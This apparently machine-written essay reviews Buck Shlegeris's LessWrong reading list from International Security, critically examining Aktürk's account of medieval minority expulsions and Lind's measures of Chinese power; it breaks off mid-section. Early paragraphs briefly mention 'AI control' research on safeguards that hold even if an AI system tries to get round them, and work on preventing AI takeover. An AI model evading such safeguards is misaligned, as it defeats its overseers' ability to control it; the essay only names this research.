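# Buck Shlegeris's 2025 Reading List from the Journal International Security

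## The post, its three articles and its readers

On 31 January 2025, the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris published a short post titled "Some articles in 'International Security' that I enjoyed" on LessWrong, a site where members post and discuss essays on reasoning, science and artificial intelligence. The post lists and comments on three articles from *International Security*, a peer-reviewed quarterly on war, force and state power.

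The oldest is Şener Aktürk's "Not So Innocent", from the Spring 2024 issue. Aktürk, a professor of international relations at Koç University in Istanbul, argues that the Catholic clergy, led by the pope, drove the destruction of Jewish and Muslim communities in medieval Western Europe. In "Back to Bipolarity", from the Fall 2024 issue, Jennifer Lind argues that the world again has two great powers, the United States and China. A great power is a state strong enough to compete seriously with the strongest state of its time. In "The Myth of a Bipartisan Golden Age for U.S. Foreign Policy", from the same issue, Jeffrey Friedman argues that Republicans and Democrats still share the main foreign-policy commitments of the early Cold War, and that their disputes come from goals that politicians have added since.

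Shlegeris came to these articles from outside the discipline. His staff page at Redwood Research lists a computer science degree from the Australian National University and earlier work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an older group working on the dangers of AI. He joined Redwood in mid-2021 and was its chief executive when he wrote the post. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed him in 2025 for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, credited Redwood with reviving work on "AI control", the design of safeguards that hold even if an AI system tries to get round them.

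### The discipline and the journal

International relations is the study of how states and other organised actors deal with one another in war, diplomacy, trade and international institutions. Most universities treat it as a branch of political science. Much of its theory starts from the fact that there is no world government to enforce states' promises. Realists explain events mainly by how power is spread among states. Liberals give more weight to trade, institutions and domestic politics, and constructivists to shared norms and beliefs. Security studies, the journal's field, covers the causes, conduct and consequences of war.

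A research programme at Harvard founded *International Security* in 1976. The programme later became the Belfer Center, which still edits the journal, while MIT Press publishes it. *International Security*'s *Submission Guidelines* name five editors (Steven Miller, Jacqueline Hazelton, Sebastian Rosato, Amanda Pearson and Monica Achen) and four kinds of article:

- policy: analyses of current security questions;
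- theory: work that proposes, tests or applies theories about the use, threat and control of force;
- history: new information about past events, or new interpretations of them;
- technology: analyses of the scientific and technical side of security.

Manuscripts are usually 8,000 to 15,000 words long. The editors send those they think suitable to two or three outside reviewers, and the reviewers and author do not learn each other's names. The editors then choose the articles for each issue from a short list of manuscripts that did well in review. The process normally takes at least eight months.

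*International Security* is very different from a policy magazine. Sean Lynn-Jones, who worked on its editorial team from 1987 to 2018, explains the difference in *Scholarly Research & Policy Relevance*. *Foreign Affairs* and *Foreign Policy* do not use academic peer review, and over the years both have moved towards pieces for a general audience. *International Security* requires full documentation, and its editors reject short papers that consist mostly of opinion. But it is unusually close to government for an academic journal. Lynn-Jones cites a 2020 survey of the field's journals which found that it publishes more articles with explicit policy recommendations than any other.

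The journal's guidelines favour articles that challenge conventional wisdom, and they quote a member of the editorial board who sees no reason to publish an article that nobody will disagree with. All three of Shlegeris's choices fit that preference. Aktürk disputes the common view that ethnic cleansing is a modern practice, Lind disputes the view that the United States is still the only great power, and Friedman disputes the view that the two parties have lost their common ground. A newcomer who reads only such articles learns what scholars argue about, but may easily mistake a challenger's position for the settled opinion of the field. Shlegeris seems aware of this risk in at least one case, since he says he infers that there is a lot of contention among scholars about Lind's claim. The journal also prints critics' letters of up to 1,000 words with the authors' replies, which are a convenient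 place to look for the other side.

### How Shlegeris chose

A friend advised Shlegeris to read the journal to learn about international relations, national security and political science. He says it gave him a clearer picture of how academics in the field think, especially about the "core power dynamics" that they believe shape relations between states. He found articles by browsing recent issues and the "most read" and "most cited" lists, and the three in the post are a few of those he most enjoyed. He writes the most about Aktürk's article, adding remarks on power and on his own failures of prediction when he reads history. His section on Friedman's article is mostly a lightly edited copy of the abstract.

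Shlegeris was struck by how much the journal's articles resembled LessWrong posts. Their authors were well informed and had neat ideas for empirical studies that could shed light on arguments their readers shared. He also found the journal far easier to read than many other academic journals. To keep it readable, the editors rarely accept highly technical papers, look for articles that an intelligent nonspecialist can follow, and encourage authors to begin with a summary of the question, the argument and what is new in it. Interested outsiders are not unusual among the journal's readers. Lynn-Jones recalls that many or most of the people who answered its 1991 reader survey were members of the public, including retired officers and officials, although the survey covered only readers who chose to mail back a form.

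The list is a narrow sample of the discipline. Two of the three articles come from one issue, and their authors, Lind and Friedman, both teach at Dartmouth College. Friedman also hosts the journal's own podcast, *The International Security Podcast*, which has an episode with Aktürk on "Not So Innocent". These ties are not evidence against the articles, but the list does draw on a small circle of scholars and on less than a year of a journal that was then almost fifty years old. The editors say they want articles that people will still read with interest after a decade or more, and it was too early to know whether these three would meet that standard.

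The post does not mention AI, and none of the three articles is mainly about arms races, deterrence or intelligence.

Shlegeris has used history and political science elsewhere in his writing about AI. In a 2024 essay, *Fields that I reference when thinking about AI takeover prevention*, he describes reading Azar Gat on the history of war and Naunihal Singh on coups. He took from Gat the point that pastoral peoples such as the Mongols repeatedly conquered much richer societies, and that wealth has reliably turned into military strength only in fairly recent times. This reading shaped his views on when one group can control another in a very unequal situation, but it gave him few specific lessons for designing AI control techniques because the settings differ so much. He considers the study of insider threats, meaning employees who abuse their access, the closest analogy. In March 2025, in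 *Control & Computer Security*, he interviewed Steve Kelly, a retired FBI special agent, about how national security bodies deal with these threats.

Shlegeris uses history more directly in *Buck's Shortform*, his running collection of notes on LessWrong. While reading about the twentieth century, he noticed that people between the 1900s and the 1970s were more willing than people today to expect a radically different future. His examples include serious talk of banning war after 1918 and Winston Churchill's campaign to convert the British navy from coal to oil. He suspects that such people would have found claims about transformative AI easier to believe. Some readers replied that people today also make plenty of grand predictions, including about AI, and that a fifty-year-old American has lived through a fair amount of upheaval.

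In another note, Shlegeris warns people who call for an AI "treaty" that in the United States the word means an agreement that needs Senate approval, and that security experts may see loose use of it as a sign of ignorance. One reply pointed out that international law defines the word more broadly. In *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast*, a conversation with his colleague Ryan Greenblatt, he reasons about states as a student of international relations might. He expects that around the time of an "intelligence explosion", a period of very fast AI progress, either a war will strip many countries of their power or those countries will get much of what they want. He does not credit the journal for any of this.

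### A syllabus built for the purpose

In the same notes, Shlegeris names *The Strategy of Conflict* and *Arms and Influence*, Thomas Schelling's 1960s books on bargaining and deterrence, among his favourite books ever. Both are also on a reading list specifically about AI, Remco Zwetsloot's *Syllabus: Artificial Intelligence and International Security* (2018). Zwetsloot compiled it after running a two-week research bootcamp at Yale on arms control and arms races. He meant it for people new to both AI and international relations, AI people who want an international relations angle, and international relations people who want to work on AI.

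Zwetsloot starts with how AI might affect international security in the short and medium term. He then sets out the strategic concepts he thinks a reader needs: bargaining, verification and enforcement, signalling, deterrence and assurance, the balance between offence and defence, and the role of norms and institutions. After that, he turns to arms control, races and comparisons between AI and nuclear, cyber and biological technology. Notes under each heading explain why he included the readings. For example, he lists a 2000 article from *International Security* on whether the United States should have attacked China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s under the question of whether a state might strike first to stop a rival from gaining a dangerous technology. He regards such a strike as a possible, if probably distant, source of risk from AI.

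At least six of Zwetsloot's readings come from *International Security*, and they range from 1984 to 2017. So the journal has material on the questions that people in AI strategy (the study of what governments, companies and researchers should do so that advanced AI goes well) most often ask, but Shlegeris's way of browsing happened to lead him to other topics. Shlegeris's three articles don't discuss AI, but Zwetsloot says that almost none of his own readings on strategic concepts mention it either, and he leaves readers to work out how each problem would appear in the context of AI. Unlike Shlegeris's list, Zwetsloot's also includes questions to guide the reading.

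It is also eight years old, and he admits to a heavy Western slant and to gaps, including domestic politics beyond arms control and international economic competition. Friedman's article is about domestic politics, and Lind's touches on economic competition by using economic size to measure power. Readers who want an introduction to arms races or verification would still do far better to start with Zwetsloot.

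### The reception on LessWrong

On 16 February 2025 Ruby, a LessWrong moderator, curated the post. Moderators curate a small number of posts, which the site features on its front page and sends to subscribers. In a comment, Ruby praised the articles, and also praised Shlegeris for bringing in ideas from another field and reminding members that they could do the same. Ruby wrote that LessWrong had once prized scholarship but now sometimes neglected it. Ruby acknowledged that many fields, especially outside the hard sciences, contain a lot of poor work, and was glad to be pointed to one where a fair amount seemed worth reading.

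Other readers added to the list. One recommended "The Myth of Multipolarity" as a reply to Lind during a dispute about China's standing. Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth, who wrote it, teach in the same Dartmouth department as Lind. Another reader linked two pieces from the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, one presenting three scenarios for the world in 2035 and the other a survey of what people expect by that year. Someone else proposed *The Dictator's Handbook*, by Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and Alastair Smith, on when and why governments harm their own citizens. Its central claim is that rulers survive by rewarding a small group of essential supporters well.

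That claim bears on an exchange in the thread between Knight Lee and Mikhail Samin about why dictators do not retire. Lee argued that powerful people are more biased than selfish. Lee thought that a selfish Stalin would have left office early and lived in comfort, but that Stalin had persuaded himself that whatever kept him in power was good for the people. Lee saw the same bias in business, and wrote that some AI labs are spending everything to race ahead and forgetting about safety, although many of their employees plead for it.

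Samin answered that retirement is dangerous for a dictator, who has committed too many crimes, has friends who depend on those crimes continuing, and may fear a lynching. Samin also doubted the order of causes, and thought the wish to stay in power probably comes before the belief in one's own goodness. Lee replied that natural selection had favoured whatever behaviour leads to power, and that it works on the mind through hidden bias, which nobody notices in themselves. On the danger of retirement, Lee said that very few dictators who allowed democratisation had suffered for it, and could find only one example, Chun Doo-hwan of South Korea, who was "pardoned after one year".

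Retired dictators have often fared worse than that. Chun was in custody from December 1995 to December 1997, and a court sentenced him to death before another reduced the sentence to life. Reynaldo Bignone, the last head of Argentina's military regime, handed power to an elected government in 1983 and was serving life sentences when he died in 2018. Gregorio Álvarez, Uruguay's last military ruler, left office in 1985, received a 25-year sentence in 2009 and died a prisoner. British police arrested Augusto Pinochet in London in 1998, eight years after he gave up the Chilean presidency, but he died without a conviction.

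A few cases cannot show how common such endings are, and some rulers did leave safely. Mathieu Kérékou of Benin lost an election in 1991, kept his freedom and won the presidency back five years later. But counting only rulers who stepped down favours Lee's side, because those who expect to be safe are the most likely to go. Pinochet, for example, kept command of the army until 1998. Lee's suggestion that a dictator could negotiate a comfortable retirement faces what political scientists call a commitment problem, because the people who promise safety today may be unable or unwilling to keep the promise later. Argentina's generals granted themselves an amnesty in September 1983, and the new Congress annulled it in December.

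None of this rules out self-deception, since a ruler can be both frightened and sincere, but it does remove Lee's main reason for thinking that fear explains little. Samin's objection has little force for AI labs, because the head of a company can normally resign without fearing prison or a mob. However, money, ambition and distrust of rivals could each keep an executive in the race, and Lee gave no evidence for favoring bias over these explanations.

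## Why medieval kings destroyed minorities that served them

In much of medieval Western Europe, Jews and Muslims legally belonged to the king as "serfs of the royal chamber". Kings taxed and borrowed from Jews, and hired Muslims as soldiers. Yet between the eleventh and sixteenth centuries, the rulers of what are now England, France, Hungary, Italy, Portugal and Spain expelled, forcibly converted or killed all their Muslim subjects and most of their Jewish ones. In *Not So Innocent* (2024), Aktürk asks why rulers destroyed people who were so useful to them.

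Aktürk argues that the clergy wanted these minorities gone and could punish kings who refused. Research on modern ethnic cleansing usually finds that governments attack minorities they suspect of siding with a foreign enemy. That explains little here, because these minorities were loyal to the king and many of the expulsions happened in peacetime. Aktürk remarks that the clergy, who answered to a ruler in Rome, resembled a fifth column more than the minorities did.

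### Three conditions and a king's choice

Aktürk thinks that three conditions had to come together, and that they did so only in Western Europe.

The clergy had to be powerful. In 1059 a papal decree gave the cardinals alone the right to elect the pope. Gregory VII, pope from 1073 to 1085, claimed the right to depose emperors and forbade kings and nobles to appoint bishops. These changes, known as the Gregorian Reforms, freed the clergy from local rulers and tied them more closely to Rome. Aktürk calls the clergy acting under the pope's leadership "papal-clerical actors".

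The clergy also had to want the minorities gone. Jews and Muslims were assets to kings who were competing with the popes for authority. The minorities' refusal to convert, even after decades under Christian rule, shook the clergy's belief that Christianity was superior, and clerics feared that Christians who mixed with them might convert instead. Church doctrine hardened over the same period. Aktürk argues that churchmen came to see people who would not convert as less than human, drawing on Julia Costa Lopez's study of medieval church law, *Beyond Eurocentrism and Orientalism* (2015).

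He treats the Fourth Lateran Council, a church assembly that Innocent III held in 1215, as the turning point. Its decrees required Jews and Muslims to dress differently, kept them indoors for the last days before Easter and barred Jews from public office. They did not order separate quarters, so he overstates what the council did when he writes that it forced Jews and Muslims into ghettos.

Finally, kings had to be vulnerable. Western Europe had dozens of small states and none strong enough to dominate the rest, so a pope could usually find one ruler willing to act against another.

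Popes had several ways to punish a king. Excommunication cut him off from the sacraments. An interdict stopped church services across a territory, which also punished his subjects. At least 57 local interdicts were in force under Innocent III. The pope could also declare a king deposed and recognise someone else, or call a crusade against him. Crusaders could earn forgiveness of their sins with as little as forty days' service, and they sometimes received a share of the ruler's lands. Innocent used most of these punishments against Raymond VI, count of Toulouse, who would not act against the southern French heretics later called Cathars. Crusaders overran Raymond's lands, and the pope recognised their leader, Simon de Montfort, as count in his place.

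A king who faced such a demand could comply, or he could resist and risk his throne. A strong enough king could ignore the Church. A king could also attack his minorities before any demand came, hoping to win the pope's favour over his rivals, which Aktürk calls outbidding. Aktürk's blog post *The West's Troubled Origins* gives Sicily and southern France as examples of resistance, and Spain and Portugal as examples of outbidding.

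A simple calculation, which is not Aktürk's own, illustrates the choice. Let V be the throne's value to a king, M the minority's value to him, and p the added risk of losing the throne if he refuses the demand. He complies when p × V is greater than M. Suppose V is 100 and M is 5. A king who faces a 10% risk expects to lose 10 by refusing, so he gives up the minority. An emperor who faces a 1% risk expects to lose only 1, so he ignores the demand. Outbidding adds a reward for complying to the left-hand side. If the pope offers the emperor a title or a claim to territory worth 6, the total is 7 and he complies too.

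Aktürk's argument is about p, which rose as the Church grew stronger. Much of the case against it is about M, which can fall if a king has already taxed a community into poverty, or if his other subjects offer him more to expel it than it pays him.

### Sicily and Lucera

The thesis fits Sicily and southern Italy best. Muslims were a majority in Sicily when the Christian Normans finished conquering it in the late eleventh century. In 1199 an imperial official, Markward von Annweiler, seized the west of the island with Muslim support. Pope Innocent III excommunicated him, put every place he stopped at under interdict and proclaimed a crusade against him, calling him "another Saladin". The pope's allies defeated Markward and his Muslim troops in July 1200.

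In the 1220s Emperor Frederick II, also king of Sicily, began deporting the island's Muslims to Lucera, a town on the Italian mainland, where they served him and his heirs as soldiers. Pope Gregory IX asked Frederick to let Dominican friars preach to the Muslims, and excommunicated him in 1239. In 1245 Pope Innocent IV declared him deposed at a church council in Lyon. The charges included his support for Muslims. Frederick nevertheless ruled until he died in 1250.

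His son Manfred took refuge in Lucera from papal troops in 1254, and the next pope called a crusade against him. The papacy offered Manfred's crown to a son of the English king and then to Charles of Anjou, a French prince. Charles defeated and killed Manfred, whose army included Muslim soldiers, at Benevento in 1266. The Muslims of Lucera then backed another heir of the old dynasty, who lost in 1268. In 1300 Charles's son, Charles II, destroyed the colony. His men sold most of the inhabitants as slaves and killed those who resisted.

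Popes clearly helped to replace a dynasty that protected Muslims with one that destroyed them, but two details fit Aktürk's argument less well. First, Frederick, not the Church, removed the Muslims from Sicily after they had rebelled against him, and he kept them as an army. But Aktürk lists Sicily in the 1220s among the cases that support him. Second, the new dynasty owed its crown to the papacy but left Lucera standing for 34 years after Benevento. When Charles II finally acted, he also made money from the sale.

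### Do the dates fit?

Aktürk rates the papacy's power in each period and sets the ratings beside the destruction of minorities. His tables, combined, look like this:

| Period | Papal power | Destruction across a kingdom or region | Local expulsions of Jews |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1059–1197 | moderate | none | 10 (from 1100) |
| 1198–1308 | very high | Muslims: Sicily, Hungary, Lucera. Jews: Anjou and Maine, England (1290), southern Italy, France (1306). Heretics: southern France | 101 |
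| 1309–1417 | moderate | Jews: France (1394) | 76 |
| 1418–1529 | high | Jews: Spain (1492), Sicily, Portugal, Navarre. Muslims: Portugal, Castile, Navarre, Aragon | 186 |

England in 1290, France in 1306 and Spain in 1492 all fit by date alone, but France in 1394 does not, as Aktürk says. However, the ratings describe the papacy as a whole, while a ruler's decision depends on the threat to him.

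In 1306 Philip IV of France had very little to fear from the papacy. His agents had seized Pope Boniface VIII three years earlier, and Boniface died within weeks. Clement V, the pope in 1306, was a Frenchman who never went to Rome. Boniface had boasted that earlier popes deposed three kings of France. Aktürk writes that Boniface deposed them himself, but Philip was king throughout Boniface's papacy.

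England also offers weak evidence of papal pressure. Aktürk describes how a monk spread the story that Jews had murdered a Christian boy in Norwich in 1144, and how the crown later made Jews wear badges and limited where they could live. These events show growing hostility, much of it from the clergy, but he cites no papal demand that Edward I expel the Jews and no threat to Edward's throne if he kept them. The closest thing to a demand was a 1286 letter, which Aktürk does not use, in which Pope Honorius IV urged the English archbishops to stop Jews and Christians from mixing.

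In Spain and Portugal the initiative often came from the kings. Manuel I of Portugal expelled his Muslim subjects while seeking papal support for his claim to Fez, in Morocco, and later boasted to the pope that he had persuaded Spain to do the same. Charles V asked Pope Clement VII to release him from his promises to his Muslim subjects before forcing them to convert in 1526. Outbidding explains this behaviour well, but it requires only that kings valued the pope's favour, not that he could depose them.

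The clearest papal demand in the article came in the 1260s, when Clement IV told James I of Aragon that he must expel his Muslims and that their usefulness was no excuse for keeping them. Aragon was not a hegemon, yet it still had Muslim communities 260 years later.

The local figures give less support than they appear to for Aktürk's claim that persecution outside France decreased while the popes lived at Avignon, from 1309 to 1377. In his table, which extends the period to 1417, expulsions outside France fell from 29 to 12. But 26 of the 29 were in England, which had no Jews left to expel after 1290. Without England, the number rose from 3 to 12. The table also counts expulsions by town, so one royal order can probably appear many times.

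### The comparison with other empires

Aktürk finds none of his three conditions in the Orthodox and Islamic empires. Byzantine and Russian emperors controlled their churches, and the Ottoman sultan was also the caliph. These empires were also much larger than any Western kingdom. Islamic law let Christians and Jews live by their own religious rules in return for a tax, and Byzantium kept some of the protections that Roman law had given Jews. About 41% of the Ottoman population was Christian in the 1520s, while England, France, Spain and Portugal had no openly Jewish or Muslim communities by the end of that decade.

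The contrast is real, but because all three conditions are missing together, we can't tell from it which of them mattered. Some cases on both sides also fit the argument poorly. The Almohads, who ruled Morocco and southern Spain in the twelfth century, forced Jews and Christians to convert, although their caliph was both ruler and religious leader. Poland was a Catholic kingdom whose clergy answered to the pope, yet it took in many of the Jews whom Western rulers expelled. The German lands had more small competing states than anywhere else in Europe, but their Jews did not disappear altogether, despite massacres and many local expulsions. Aktürk includes Hungary in his study but leaves out Poland and most of Germany.

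### Popes, usury and money

Popes also protected Jews. From about 1120 they repeatedly issued the bull *Sicut Judaeis*, which forbade Christians to kill Jews, baptise them by force or disturb their festivals. Innocent III, the central figure in Aktürk's account, reissued it in 1199. Rebecca Rist, in *Popes and Jews, 1095–1291* (2016), finds that popes mostly reacted to petitions and events, and that they combined protection with restrictions. This is hard to reconcile with a steady campaign to eradicate Jews. Aktürk could answer that the bull did not forbid expulsion, and that friars carried out most of the anti-Jewish work locally. That answer would fairly defend his claim about the clergy but weaken his claim about papal leadership.

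Aktürk also treats limits on royal power as victories for the clergy. He counts Magna Carta, the charter that rebel barons forced on King John of England in 1215, as one of these victories because some of its clauses restricted debts owed to Jews. But Pope Innocent III took John's side and annulled the charter within weeks. Many of the barons owed money to Jewish lenders, so they had their own reasons to want those clauses.

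Rowan Dorin's work on moneylending raises a more serious problem. Dorin, a historian of medieval Europe, shows in *No Return* that rulers also expelled Christian moneylenders, most of them from northern Italy. In 1274 a church council at Lyon ordered authorities everywhere to expel foreign usurers (people who lent at interest) and threatened those who refused with excommunication and interdict. The order drew on what French kings were already doing, according to *Canon law and the problem of expulsion* (2013), and Dorin's dissertation, *Banishing Usury* (2015), also traces it to secular precedents. So although the order looks like the kind of pressure Aktürk describes, in this case the Church copied the kings. Dorin's chapter on the years up to 1400 is titled "Ignoring Expulsion", and its subtitle refers to evasion by bishops and inaction by popes.

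Dorin's work also gives Aktürk some support. According to a review of the book in *Reviews in History*, theology was the main cause of the thirteenth-century French expulsions, while financial exploitation played a larger part in England. The Lyon order did eventually frighten some rulers. In 1434 two Italian counts who had let Jews lend money on their lands wrote to the pope because they feared they had excommunicated themselves.

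Economic explanations focus on how much the minority was worth to the king. Katznelson (2005) points out in *To Give Counsel and to Consent* that Edward I announced the expulsion of England's Jews in July 1290, while parliament was sitting. Parliament granted him a very large tax that year, and by then the Jews had little left to give him. Katznelson puts their number at two to three thousand, down from a peak of five thousand, whereas Aktürk's table has 15,000. The trade was even more explicit in Anjou and Maine, where Charles II made the remaining population pay a tax in return for expelling the Jews. These cases show that a king could profit from an expulsion without any threat from the pope. They do not rule out clerical influence, because the people who voted for the taxes may have wanted the Jews gone partly because of what priests had taught them.

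Aktürk takes his local figures from a dataset that the economists Anderson, Johnson and Koyama (2013) built to test a different explanation, cold weather. It covers 1,366 persecutions of Jews in 936 European cities between 1100 and 1800. They found that a growing season one standard deviation colder than average raised the chance of a persecution by 0.5 to 1 percentage point, from a baseline of 2%. The effect was strongest where the soil was poor or the state weak. Bad harvests cannot explain why a whole kingdom expelled its Jews for good, but they help to explain local violence that Aktürk attributes to papal power in his table.

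The language of the expulsion orders does not resolve the matter either. According to *The State and the Jews*, from the Center for Online Judaic Studies, rulers always justified expulsion in the Church's terms, even though they had usually weighed the costs and benefits much as they had when they first invited Jews to settle.

In a June 2024 interview for *The International Security Podcast*, Aktürk rejected the common view that kings' state-building and greed were the main cause of religious persecution. His 2025 book in Turkish, whose title translates as *The Origins of the Modern World*, may have moved towards that view. In an admiring review, Osman Kepenek (2026) says the book ties the destruction of minorities to economic rivalry, taxation and political centralisation, and presents it as a rational policy in the interests of the state. Ariel Salzmann's *The Exclusionary West*, due in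 June 2027, will offer another answer to the same puzzle. Her publisher's description stresses the growth of secular states and markets, and the use of minorities as bargaining chips.

### Jews under the pope's own rule

The popes ruled their own state in central Italy, and they never expelled its Jews in the 470 years that Aktürk studies. Some of the Jews expelled from Spain and Portugal even settled there. Aktürk sees this as strong confirmation of his argument, because Jews there were the pope's own assets rather than a rival's, as they were elsewhere.

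The survival of Jewish communities under papal rule does support the political half of Aktürk's argument. It counts against the religious half, because clerics who thought Jews inhuman and feared their influence should have acted first where nobody could stop them. It also fits a simpler explanation, that popes followed their own bulls of protection. In 1569 Pius V expelled the Jews from all his territories except Rome and Ancona. They were as much the pope's subjects as before, so that status alone had not kept them safe. But papal policy towards Jews had become much harsher from the 1550s. The communities' earlier survival is therefore weaker evidence for Aktürk's argument than he claims.

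### What Shlegeris took from it

In Shlegeris's summary, the Church attacked minorities to strengthen itself against kings. He was surprised that he had not seen earlier that persecuting heretics and infidels was "straightforwardly motivated". Aktürk does argue that the Church sought power, but he insists that it had religious motives too. He said so again in a September 2024 interview, the Belfer Center's *How Medieval Ethnoreligious Cleansing Shaped Western Europe*.

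Aktürk attributes the alliance between kings and minorities to the minorities' legal dependence on the crown. Shlegeris gives another reason, that Jews and Muslims did not care whether the Church had excommunicated the king. This is a good addition, since a king in trouble with the pope would value subjects whose loyalty the pope could not dissolve.

Shlegeris most liked how the article made power look strange. He was raised religious and lost his faith, and when he reads that a pope threatened to excommunicate someone, part of him objects that the threat is fake. But a king's power is "kind of fake" too, since it depends on the people around him expecting one another to obey, not on magic. Those expectations let a king set up what game theorists call coordination games, where each person's best move depends on what the others will do. A baron is better off staying loyal if he thinks everyone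 else will, but if he thinks the others are about to desert, he is better off not being the last to do so.

Excommunication could therefore work even on people who doubted its spiritual force, because it gave everyone a public reason to expect others to desert the king. But it could take years. Innocent III put England under interdict in 1208 because King John refused his choice of archbishop, and John gave in only five years later, when the king of France was preparing to invade. The pope's sentence made it easier for others to attack John, but they still needed an army to do it.

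Shlegeris's other lesson is that he often fails to guess what happens next in history because part of him shies away from ideas that seem too evil. He first noticed this when reading about the Warsaw Uprising of 1944, in which the Polish resistance rose against the Germans as the Soviet army approached. In his account, the Soviets waited outside the city while the Germans destroyed the resistance, because Stalin wanted fewer people left who could lead opposition to him.

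Historians disagree about how much of this was deliberate. The rising began on 1 August. Around that date, German tanks counterattacked north-east of the city and badly damaged the leading Soviet tank army, which had already outrun its supplies. David Glantz, a historian of the Red Army, judges that German resistance was strong enough to prevent a rescue until early September, whatever Stalin wanted.

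Stalin's other actions are stronger evidence against him than the halt. For weeks he refused to let British and American planes land on Soviet airfields after dropping supplies to the Poles, though allowing it would have required almost nothing of him. His troops reached the river bank opposite the city centre in mid-September but gave the Poles little help as they fought on until 2 October. Stalin was probably willing to see the resistance destroyed, but in August he may not have had to make that choice.

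This makes Warsaw a poor test of the lesson. A reader who had guessed the worst would have been right about the outcome but partly wrong about the cause. Surprises like this one are also easier to remember than the times when a ruler could have been cruel and wasn't. To find out whether he underrates cruelty, Shlegeris would need to write down his guesses before reading on, including for cases like Aragon, where the king kept his Muslim subjects despite an order to expel them.

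## Whether the United States and China are the only great powers

Aktürk's argument depends partly on how power was divided among the states of medieval Western Europe. International relations scholars study a similar question for the whole world by counting the great powers, the states strong enough to compete at the top. They call this number polarity. A world is unipolar if it has one great power, bipolar if it has two, and multipolar if it has three or more.

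Many realists think polarity, the number of great powers, affects the risk of war. In a multipolar world, states depend on allies who may change sides or leave the fighting to others, so governments can easily misjudge who would win. Kenneth Waltz, the theorist most closely associated with the idea, thought two great powers were safer because they need allies less and can judge each other's strength more accurately. But two great powers also compete everywhere, and Barry Posen, whom Lind quotes, calls bipolarity "a system of chronic overreaction". William Wohlforth argues that a single dominant state is the safest arrangement because its lead is too obvious for anyone to challenge. Others reply that such a state is free to attack weaker countries. Lind's *Foreign Affairs* article *The Multipolar Mirage* (2025) lists American military action in Afghanistan, Iraq, Libya and Serbia.

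There are few historical cases for testing these theories. Toft (2025), in *From Unipolarity to Bipolarity*, counts only four changes of polarity since 1900, including one he thinks is still under way. The Cold War, the only clearly bipolar period in that time, was also the first in which rivals had nuclear weapons, so it is hard to tell whether bipolarity or nuclear weapons kept the peace.

### How Lind measures a great power

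Although scholars disagree about what power is, they largely agree on which states were great powers in the past. Lind bases her method on that agreement and does not define power. She takes a list of great powers from 1820 to 1990, compiled during the Cold War by the political scientists Melvin Small and J. David Singer, and looks for statistics that identify the same states.

For each decade with usable data, Lind divides each great power's GDP, GDP per capita, military spending and number of troops by those of the leading state. The leading state was Britain until 1890 and the United States from 1900. She does the same with GDP multiplied by GDP per capita, because GDP alone makes large, poor countries look stronger than they are. A good measure should give the great powers high scores and everyone else low ones. For each measure, Lind calls the middle half of the great powers' scores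 the normal range, and uses the bottom of that range as the threshold for a great power.

GDP per capita fails the test because many small, rich countries score high on it and some great powers score low. Japan was near or below the bottom of the range before the Second World War, when it had one of the world's most advanced navies. The Soviet Union never passed 37% of the American level, but it launched the first satellite. National averages also hide differences within a country. Lind points out that about 50 million people live in cities such as Beijing and Shanghai, where output per person is far above the Chinese average.

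The other four measures pass. These are the results, with China's recent scores beside them:

| Share of the leading state's figure | Middle half of great powers | Median | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP | 17–45% | 27% | 130% |
| Composite metric | 8–28% | 15% | 36% |
| Military spending | 23–105% | 48% | 32% |
| Troops | 88–267% | 175% | 153% |

China is far above the median on both economic measures and below it on both military ones. Buck Shlegeris misses this when he says in his summary that China is more powerful by these metrics than a typical great power that was not the leader. Lind claims only that China's armed forces fall within the normal range.

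The economic scores depend on how one converts currencies. Lind uses purchasing power parity, which adjusts for China's lower prices, and her historical figures do the same. At market exchange rates, China's GDP was about 65% of America's in 2023, which is still well above the median. The composite metric falls much further, because for any two countries:

composite ratio = (GDP ratio)² ÷ population ratio

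China has about 4.2 times as many people as the United States. At market exchange rates, the formula gives about 10%, which is within the normal range but below the median. At purchasing power parity, it gives about 40%, close to the 42% that Toft reports and a little above Lind's figure.

Lind measures military spending at market exchange rates, which make China look weaker. She cites an estimate that adjusting for Chinese prices would add well over $100 billion to China's military spending. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) put Chinese military spending at about $296 billion in 2023 and American spending at $916 billion, so an extra $100 billion would raise China's score from 32% to 43%. The difference between China's economic and military scores therefore comes partly from using two different exchange rates.

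The threshold has a more serious weakness. Lind sets it above the bottom quarter of the accepted cases, so a quarter of them fall below it on each measure. She then looks for states that clear it on all four measures, which even fewer of those cases would do. Her list for 1950 to 1990 has six great powers: the United States, the Soviet Union, China, Britain, France and Germany. Yet in an interview with Brian Kot, *Jennifer Lind* (2025), she said that only the United States and the Soviet Union had both the economic and the military strength. So four of the six fail her test, and if her list is right, the Cold War was not bipolar.

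Lind acknowledges in a footnote that scholars disagree about which states were great powers after 1950. But counting the disputed cases of Britain, France and West Germany lowers the threshold for military spending, because they spent far less on their armed forces than the United States did. Without them, the threshold would be higher than 23%, and China might not meet it.

### The Soviet Union and the states left out

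The comparison with the Soviet Union avoids most of these problems, because almost everyone accepts that it was a superpower. Its GDP peaked at about 44% of America's, and its composite score was 16% of America's in 1970. (Lind gives 37% for peak GDP in one passage, but that is her figure for GDP per capita. Multiplying 44% by 37% gives the composite score of 16%.) China is far ahead of the Soviet Union on both measures.

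China is behind only in military spending. The Soviet Union matched the United States there by spending 12–14% of its GDP on defence, while China spends an estimated 1.7–2%. If China doubled that share, it would pass the historical median and still have a much lighter burden than the Soviet Union did.

Here Lind gives China some credit for forces it has not built, but she does not do this for Germany and Japan. They have the economies of great powers but spend only 7% and 5% as much as the United States on defence. She calls them latent powers and thinks neither is likely to arm heavily enough to change that. Treating them differently is reasonable because China is already within the normal range, while they are far below it.

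India passes on GDP and troops but scores only 6% on the composite metric and 8% or 10% on military spending (the article gives both figures). Lind considers it the most likely third great power. She notes that such scores can change quickly, as China's composite score rose from 2% in 1990 to the 8% threshold in 2002.

Russia is at the low end of the composite range and well below the line for military spending. Even after wartime increases, its military spending in 2024 was about 15% of America's, by SIPRI's figures. Russia's failure to defeat Ukraine, which Lind also counts against it, is a poor test of whether it is a great power. The United States failed in Vietnam and the Soviet Union in Afghanistan, and both remained great powers. Ukraine has also received about €250 billion in Western aid, by Toft's count.

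### One great power, or several

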